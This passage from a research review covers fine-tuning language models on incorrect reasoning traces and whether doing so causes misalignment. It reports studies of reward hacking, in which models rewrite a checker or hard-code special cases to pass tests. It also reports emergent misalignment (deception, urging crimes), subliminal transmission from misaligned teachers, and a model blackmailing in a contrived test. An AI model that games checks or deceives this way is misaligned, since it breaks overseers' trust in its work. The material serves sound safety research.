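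The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on GSM8K. After that training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.5% on MMLU when it had started from GLOW and 72.8% when it had started from ordinary SFT on the mixed data.

### Training against wrong traces

GLOW still teaches the student to imitate wrong traces. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues instead trained students to avoid them. They used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and trained two 7B models on datasets of 8,000 to 128,000 examples.

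Setlur and colleagues first sampled correct traces from the trained student itself and found that these helped as much as doubling the data from the larger models. But adding more correct traces for the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it did harm. They blamed irrelevant or mistaken steps in traces with right answers. When they deliberately inserted such steps, training on the altered traces made the student worse.

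They then used wrong traces with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Pairing whole right traces with whole wrong ones did not beat plain SFT. Training on such pairs penalises even the sound steps in the wrong trace and rewards even the poor steps in the right one.

The remedy was to give credit to individual steps. Let $Q_i$ be the chance of reaching the right answer when a model continues the solution from step $i$. The advantage of the step is then

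$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

In one of the paper's problems, 4 apples and 3 pears cost \$25, and 7 apples and 6 pears cost \$49. Suppose a student that has written down both equations goes on to solve the problem 60% of the time. Doubling the first equation so that the pears cancel might raise this to 90%, an advantage of +0.3. Adding the equations gives $11x + 9y = 74$, which is true but unhelpful, and might lower the chance to 30%. If the student then guesses that a pear costs \$5, the chance falls to zero. Checking only whether each step is true would accept the addition, even though its advantage is negative.

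The researchers sampled continuations to find the first step after which a wrong attempt was likely to fail, then paired the attempt up to that step with a correct solution. This *per-step DPO* matched the accuracy that plain SFT would have reached with about eight times as much data. The gain in accuracy is more modest, because the error rate of SFT fell slowly with more data in their experiments, roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of examples. Eight times the data therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

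The method needs good estimates of $Q$, which it gets from the student's own continuations. If the student has memorised a shortcut, continuations that use it may succeed on the training problems, and the method then reinforces the shortcut. On a toy path-finding task, per-step DPO sharply reduced test errors when started from a lightly trained student, but gave no improvement when started from an over-trained one.

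#### A bounded penalty for wrong answers

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses negative weights without pairs or step estimates. A negative weight in the usual loss causes training to collapse. If a wrong trace has probability $p$ and weight −0.2, it contributes $0.2\log p$ to the loss. Every tenfold cut in $p$ lowers the loss by another 0.46, so training can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by driving $p$ towards zero, damaging everything else the student has learned. This is the same unending push as in the rectangle example.

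The researchers therefore keep the logarithm for right answers and replace $\log p$ with $p$ for wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{right}} \log p \;+\; 0.2\sum_{\text{wrong}} p.$$

The second sum can't fall below zero, so the penalty stops growing once a wrong answer is unlikely. Taken literally, a penalty on the probability of a whole trace would have almost no effect, because a trace of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about $10^{-46}$. The paper's discussion of confident tokens suggests that the team applied the penalty to each token, which gives a token with probability $p$ an effective weight of $-0.2p$. The penalty then pushes down hardest on the tokens that the student predicts most confidently, which in a mostly sound trace include the results of correct arithmetic.

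In the main experiment, each student model generated eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems or 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, a larger collection. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics tests.

| Student | Before training | MATH data, correct only → RIFT | NuminaMath data, correct only → RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5 | 25.6 → 37.0 | 35.9 → 37.7 |
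| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0 | 45.8 → 48.7 | 45.4 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 42.4 → 44.3 | 39.0 → 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43.0 | 37.9 → 44.0 | – |

RIFT did better in all seven comparisons, usually by two to four points. Liu and colleagues also report higher pass@8, with gains of 1.4 to 2.7 points for the three Qwen students. These figures exclude the 1.5B student on MATH data because its row for correct-only training repeats another model's scores.

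The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong traces, because the correct-only students trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and the RIFT students at a fifth of that. The difference in learning rate may matter most for the DeepSeek model, which could already reason at length. It lost five points with correct-only training and stayed near its starting level with RIFT, but the lower learning rate alone might have kept it there.

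Weights of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 on the wrong traces gave nearly the same accuracy (37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%). A run with a weight of zero and the same learning rate would show whether the penalty affects accuracy, but the researchers don't report one.

### Masking harmful steps in coding agents

Liu and colleagues suggest step-level rewards as a next stage, because one small mistake can spoil a mostly correct solution. Developers of coding agents already use a simpler version, since an agent takes dozens of actions to fix a software issue and a failed attempt may contain many useful ones.

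In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 Sonnet label the steps of 5,000 failed attempts as good, unnecessary or harmful, at a cost of \$660. Harmful steps get a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. The harmful steps stay in the student's input, so the student can learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make it.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a June 2026 blog post from JetBrains Research, gives an example in which an agent violates its instructions by editing the code before it has reproduced the bug. Training skips that step but includes the later ones, in which the agent writes a faulty test script and then corrects it.

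The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, tested on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The share of issues solved is an average over at least seven runs of the test.

| Training data | Attempts used | Issues solved | pass@7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | – |
| Failed | 5,000 | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failed, harmful steps masked | 5,000 | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Successful and failed | 10,000 | 28.5% | 43.8% |
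| Successful | 5,000 | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Successful, plus failed with harmful steps masked | 10,000 | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| Both kinds, harmful steps masked in both | 10,000 | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Training on failed attempts alone raised the student's score from 7.0% to 28.5%, about nine tenths of the improvement from successful attempts. Adding failed attempts to the successful ones without masking lowered the score by 2.4 points compared with training on successful attempts alone. When the harmful steps in the failed attempts were masked, the score was 1.3 points above that baseline.

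The 1.3-point gain, equal to six or seven issues, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. But Slinko and colleagues report that two students trained with different random seeds differ by 1.1 points on average. The student in the best condition also saw twice as many attempts as the one trained on successes alone. Its pass@7 was no higher, so masking didn't increase the range of issues the student could solve.

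The evidence that masking improves training on failed attempts is firmer, because the researchers trained three student models without masking and two with it. Masking raised the score by 1.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.8. JetBrains Research gives a larger gap in the blog post, 27.7% without masking against 29.7% with it, but 27.7% is the lowest of the three unmasked runs.

On 444 steps that people had labelled, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged as harmful were not. These errors may be why masking the successful attempts as well lowered the score by 2.8 points. *SWE-Lego* (2026) instead searched the terminal output for error messages, masked the actions that caused them, and gained over two points. Error messages are a more reliable sign of a bad step than a model's judgment, but they can't be used to detect a valid edit to the wrong file.

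### Training towards the filtered distribution

The methods so far reweight wrong traces to get more out of them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to remove wrong answers without losing variety among the right ones. Its target, $p^{+}$, is the filtered distribution from the first section with the student before fine-tuning as its own teacher, so it keeps every correct solution in its original proportion. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the loss of diversity depends on which divergence from this target is minimised. Filtered SFT minimises the *forward* divergence, $\sum_y p^{+}\log(p^{+}/\pi_\theta)$, which is large if the student gives any correct solution far too little probability. Reinforcement learning comes close to minimising the *reverse* divergence, $\sum_y \pi_\theta\log(\pi_\theta/p^{+})$, which heavily penalises wrong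 answers but hardly penalises a student that drops some right ones.

In the rectangle example, filtering the teacher's traces pushed A up by 0.05 and B by 0.20. If the student samples its own traces and receives a reward of 1 for right answers, the average push on trace $j$ is $p_j(c_j - 0.5)$, which is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B. The push on the wrong traces is the same in both cases. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the method that the student already samples more often. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) formally analyses this bias.

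Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences with a parameter $\alpha$, which runs from the forward divergence at 0 to the reverse at 1. (It is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in GLOW.) The student samples its own answers, and each gets the weight

$$\min\!\left(\left(\frac{p^{+}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

minus the average for the other samples of the same problem. Suppose that the untrained student gave A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.1, so their targets are 0.8 and 0.2, and that training has since moved them to 0.9 and 0.05. The ratios are 0.89 for A and 4 for B. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the powers are 0.92 and 2.83, so the method pushes about three times harder for the neglected solution whenever the student samples it. At $\alpha = 0.999$, both are practically 1, and the weight depends only on whether the answer is right.

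The method was tested on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. A 7B prover was trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| $\alpha = 0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| $\alpha = 0.75$ | 64.8% | 86.5% |
| $\alpha = 0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
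| $\alpha = 0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

Raising $\alpha$ increased accuracy on the first attempt but reduced coverage. The student trained with GRPO solved 11 fewer of the 200 problems within 256 attempts than the untrained one, and for one problem it wrote 16 identical proofs. Coverage rose by only four problems at $\alpha = 0.25$, so the evidence is stronger that low values of $\alpha$ raise accuracy without the loss of coverage that GRPO causes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes a related approach, adding a distribution-matching term to reinforcement learning.

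Without the cap of 10 on the ratio, training was also unstable at $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less. If the student samples a correct proof that it now considers very unlikely, the uncapped ratio can reach the thousands, and that single trace can dominate an update.

The researchers prove that filtered SFT is the case $\alpha = 0$ with traces sampled once from the base model. In their proof, each problem's update is multiplied by $1/\rho(x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the pass rate. They drop this factor because it doesn't change the direction of the update for that problem, but it does matter across problems because it cancels the filter's weighting by pass rate. The forward divergence therefore restores weight to hard problems, as long as the student solves them occasionally. The experiment trained only on problems known to be solvable, so it doesn't cover problems with no correct trace.

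### When the answer key is wrong

Lean's checker makes almost no mistakes, unlike the checks for most mathematics and science data. Suppose that the reference answer to a problem is wrong, and that one of eight traces makes the same mistake while the other seven are right. The rules then assign these weights:

| Rule | Trace that repeats the mistake | Each of the seven right traces |
|---|---|---|
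| Keep everything | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness filter | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus average | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| RIFT | 1 | −0.2 |

The filter throws away seven good examples, and the last two rules train the student against them. GLOW would treat all eight alike unless the student learned some of them faster.

If the check instead rejects every right answer because of its format, all eight traces fail. The filter then drops the problem, and an average baseline also gives every trace a weight of zero. RIFT's fixed penalty pushes the student away from all eight. In the *TinyV* study, 38.5% of the rejected responses had right answers, so a developer with a similar checker would apply more than a third of the negative weights to traces with right answers.

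## Effects on misaligned behaviour

Training on wrong answers might make a student model *misaligned*, meaning that it acts against the interests or intentions of the people it serves, for example by deceiving them or encouraging crimes. If so, developers would have a reason to filter out wrong answers even when doing so doesn't improve test scores.

### Bad answers in one narrow field

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests paired with insecure code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

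Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the effect in other fields (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each field they generated one set of correct answers, one with obvious errors and one with subtle errors, and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set. They then graded the copies' replies to 44 prompts for malice and for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

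The copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned, and those trained on bad answers became misaligned in every field. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of that gap may come from the grading, because copies trained on obvious errors gave more absurd replies, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

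Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Below those shares, the fine-tuned models scored zero for misalignment, although a warning sign appeared inside the model when only 5% of the answers were bad. The sign was a feature that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", which they found with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

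One hypothesis is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so fine-tuning on it would make the model more likely to imitate that character, including its other behaviour.

Correct data can reverse the effect quickly. The misaligned model's score fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step. However, *Conditional misalignment* reports that such fixes can hide the problem, which returns when a prompt contains cues from the original bad data.

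### Deliberate errors and honest mistakes

The bad answers in these experiments came from a model that had been told to answer badly, whereas a teacher writing reasoning traces tries to solve the problem and sometimes fails. By the persona explanation, this difference should matter, because a helpful but fallible assistant also makes mistakes. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found some support for this in one 14B model. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model more strongly towards broad misalignment than a step on the same code framed as educational.

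Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, came closest to testing mild errors. They asked a model for wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, then had it make each solution worse three times. A second model rated how wrong each version was, and the team sorted the versions into five groups.

| Group | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | Half of 240 is 120, and 90% of 120 is 110 | 110 |
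| Middle | The maximum is 360, and 90% of 360 is 324 | 324 |
| Worst | The program earned 10% of 480, which is 480 × 0.5 | 240 |

Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions after fine-tuning on the mildest mathematics errors, and to over 60% after fine-tuning on the worst. Errors in trivia, cooking and sports showed the same trend. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the training answers before fine-tuning, the more misaligned it became.

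Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the harm comes from training a model to assert things it still represents as false. To test this, they taught models false versions of 12 news events with two kinds of dataset. One came from a model instructed to assert the false version, and the other described a coherent world in which that version was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

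If they are right, an honest mistake should do little harm when it is plausible to the student. The risk would be greater when a strong student learns from a weak teacher, as in the experiment by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues in which a 0.5B model taught a 7B one. It would also be greater when a developer asks a teacher to justify a wrong reference answer, because the teacher then produces an argument for a false claim on request. Nobody has tested either prediction.

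Even the mildest errors in *Knowingly Wrong* were made on request, in solutions of a few lines. No published study appears to have measured misalignment after training on a competent teacher's unintentional mistakes. Researchers who trained students on wrong-answer traces measured accuracy. Many of their datasets had a far higher share of wrong answers than the 25% share of bad health advice that caused misalignment, and some consisted entirely of wrong answers, so testing those students for misalignment would be an easy way to start.

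Studies of human-written text offer only indirect evidence about wrong-answer traces, because the traces are model-written answers to questions. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary human data caused broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned beforehand. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written web documents about villains and domination. The documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but model-written questions and answers based on them did.

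A test of whether incorrect traces cause misalignment would need a control student trained on correct traces, because correct data can also change behaviour. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), ordinary GSM8K training raised the misalignment rate of Qwen3-4B by 8.7 points and changed the rates of three other models by less than half a point. Training on simple reading questions about the stories in the same problems lowered the rate in all four. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates depend on the judge model and its cut-offs, and that lost ability can look like misalignment. Training on wrong answers can reduce ability, so a careless test could overstate how much misalignment they cause.

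### Cheating that the answer check accepts

Some misbehaviour produces answers that pass a correctness check. *Reward hacking*, for example, means satisfying a developer's test without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies it with the number game Countdown. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the program that checks the solution, and it can edit both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target number, or rewrite the checker to accept any answer.

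The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 traces and sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues applied the usual filter and kept the 15,599 traces that passed the tests. About 190 of these (about 1.2%) were cheats. The filter could not remove them because they were designed to pass the tests. It did remove honest failures, so only cheating traces could remain for puzzles that the teacher could not solve.

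The team then trained students with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests. Two of eight models learned to cheat without first training on the filtered traces. When the other models trained on the traces first, some of them also learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B eventually cheated more than 96% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. This comparison does not separate the effect of the cheats from that of the other 98.8% of the data. In another test, where every dataset had 2,000 examples, students generally began cheating earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were, which supports the cheats as the cause.

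Checking each solution against the original puzzle would have caught all of these cheats. A developer can do that for Countdown, where the rules fit in a few lines of code, but it is much harder for most software.

#### Honest programs with suspicious reasoning

A student model can also learn to cheat from data that contains no examples of cheating. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) used short programming tasks in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong. Honest programs fail that test, and only programs with a special case for it pass every test, so an ordinary unit-test filter would keep the cheating programs and discard the honest ones.

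Azarbal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions under a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It cheated in 28% of its attempts. They sampled ten attempts per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the dataset with a judge model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction to cheat from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples.

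The student cheated significantly more often on new tasks of the same kind, although every program in its training data was honest. A control student, trained on honest programs with the instruction left in, cheated less than before.

The check had examined the programs but not the reasoning behind them. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one trace, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error, considered adding a special case, and then wrote a correct program. Training on that trace reinforces considering the special case as well as writing the correct program. Without the instruction in the prompt, the student learns to consider special cases unasked.

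Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training. In every model, cheating was more common than after the control training. The increase may therefore depend on the student rarely cheating at first, so that learning to think about cheating outweighs the example of honest programs. The team has tested only this kind of task, and thinks the mechanism almost certainly does not explain why today's leading models cheat. Training on the programs without their reasoning would show how much the traces matter, but the team had not done this when it published.

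*Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes a related result for answers that cheat harmlessly. Its training data contained low-quality answers that exploited a stated scoring rule, and a judge had removed anything dishonest or dangerous. Students trained on this data exploited scoring rules they had not seen before.

### Correct traces from a misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's traces even when the traces contain no visible sign of it. A student trained on number sequences from a teacher that liked owls came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or mathematics traces from a misaligned teacher, even though Cloud and colleagues had kept only the mathematics traces with correct answers.

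An answer check cannot prevent a teacher from passing misalignment on to a student, because the filter keeps the teacher's correct traces in their original proportions. Suppose that becoming misaligned has made a teacher begin 60% of its solutions with "We compute" and 40% with "First", when it used to begin half with each. Both openings lead to the right answer, so the filtered data keeps the 60 to 40 ratio. Each such preference is trivial, but a dataset contains thousands of them, and the student learns them all.

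Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention it, seems to need a teacher and student with the same starting parameters. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have seen it reliably only in such pairs. The paper's mathematics experiment removes GSM8K traces that have wrong answers or mention the trait. A student that starts with the teacher's parameters can probably match the teacher's small preferences most easily by changing in the same way the teacher did, so it acquires the trait too. This would make self-training, where a model learns from its own filtered traces, the most exposed setting.

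*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) measured how much misalignment passes from a teacher model to a student through mathematics training. The researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad medical or sports answers to make them misaligned, then used these copies as teachers for the original model. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned replies to medical and sports questions.

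| Student's training | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's harmless replies on many topics | 57.6% |
| SFT on the teacher's MATH solutions | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's word probabilities on its MATH solutions | 28.0% |
| Matching the teacher's word probabilities on the dataset's own answers | 21.8% |

The teachers gave misaligned replies 83.3% of the time. Students trained on mathematics gave them much less often than students trained on general conversation, even with more than six times as many examples. Their rate was still nearly four times that of the untrained model.

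The last row gives the clearest evidence that correctness does not help. Its text came from the MATH dataset, so the teacher's mistakes could not have influenced it. The teacher supplied only the probabilities that the student learned to match, and these were enough to transmit the trait. Plain SFT on the same answers would carry no signal from the teacher. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe training depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the content of the data.

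van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiments with numbers, code and reasoning traces, and their results supported the original claims. When they tested new traits, tasks and models, transmission varied widely, and one model showed almost none. Rewording the data may not prevent transmission. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits also pass through paraphrased text, where a keyword search would not find them.

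### Removing the examples that seem responsible

Besides checking answers, developers could look for the training examples that teach an unwanted behaviour. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3 7B, an open model. They fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents sampled from its developers' SFT data and chose seven behaviours that seemed to appear during this training. These included using bold text, leaning liberal on political questions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

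The researchers scored every document by how much it seemed to contribute to each behaviour. They tried a language model as judge, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations (a *probe*), and methods that estimate each document's influence on the trained model. They then deleted the 10% or 25% of documents with the highest scores, retrained the model and compared it with one trained after deleting the same number of documents at random.

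For most behaviours, targeted deletion did no better than random deletion. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents combined words such as "feelings" and "valid", but removing the top 10% of documents did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid. Deleting all bold formatting from the training text did not reduce the share of answers that used it. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours. Refusal was the exception. Deletion reduced it, and adding the deleted documents to the coding data brought it back.

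Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in an earlier training stage, as parts of an assistant character. If so, almost any assistant-style data would bring them out, and no small set of documents would be responsible. Their tests used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so full-scale training might give different results.

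The same methods worked when the cause was narrow and concentrated. Rosser and Lee produced emergent misalignment with a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and had each method delete half of the data.

| Method of choosing what to delete | Bad advice left in the data | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50% | 13.94% |
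| Influence estimate (EK-FAC) | 29% | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 32% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 24% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 3% | 0.00% |

The judge removed 97% of the bad advice, and the misalignment disappeared. A correctness filter should likewise work when the harmful examples are the ones with wrong answers. The activation method left slightly more bad advice in the data than the influence estimate did, but the resulting model showed half as much misalignment, so which examples are removed matters as well as how many.

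Results from Google DeepMind suggest that replacing responses can remove a trait when deleting them does not. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied three traits of a Gemini model that had been through SFT but no later training: confusion about the date, negative emotion, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. It traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher that wrote the SFT responses. For both traits, it found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's responses removed the trait, while dropping the prompts did not. The new responses must have trained the student away from the trait, which deletion cannot do. Switching teachers had less effect on negative emotion.
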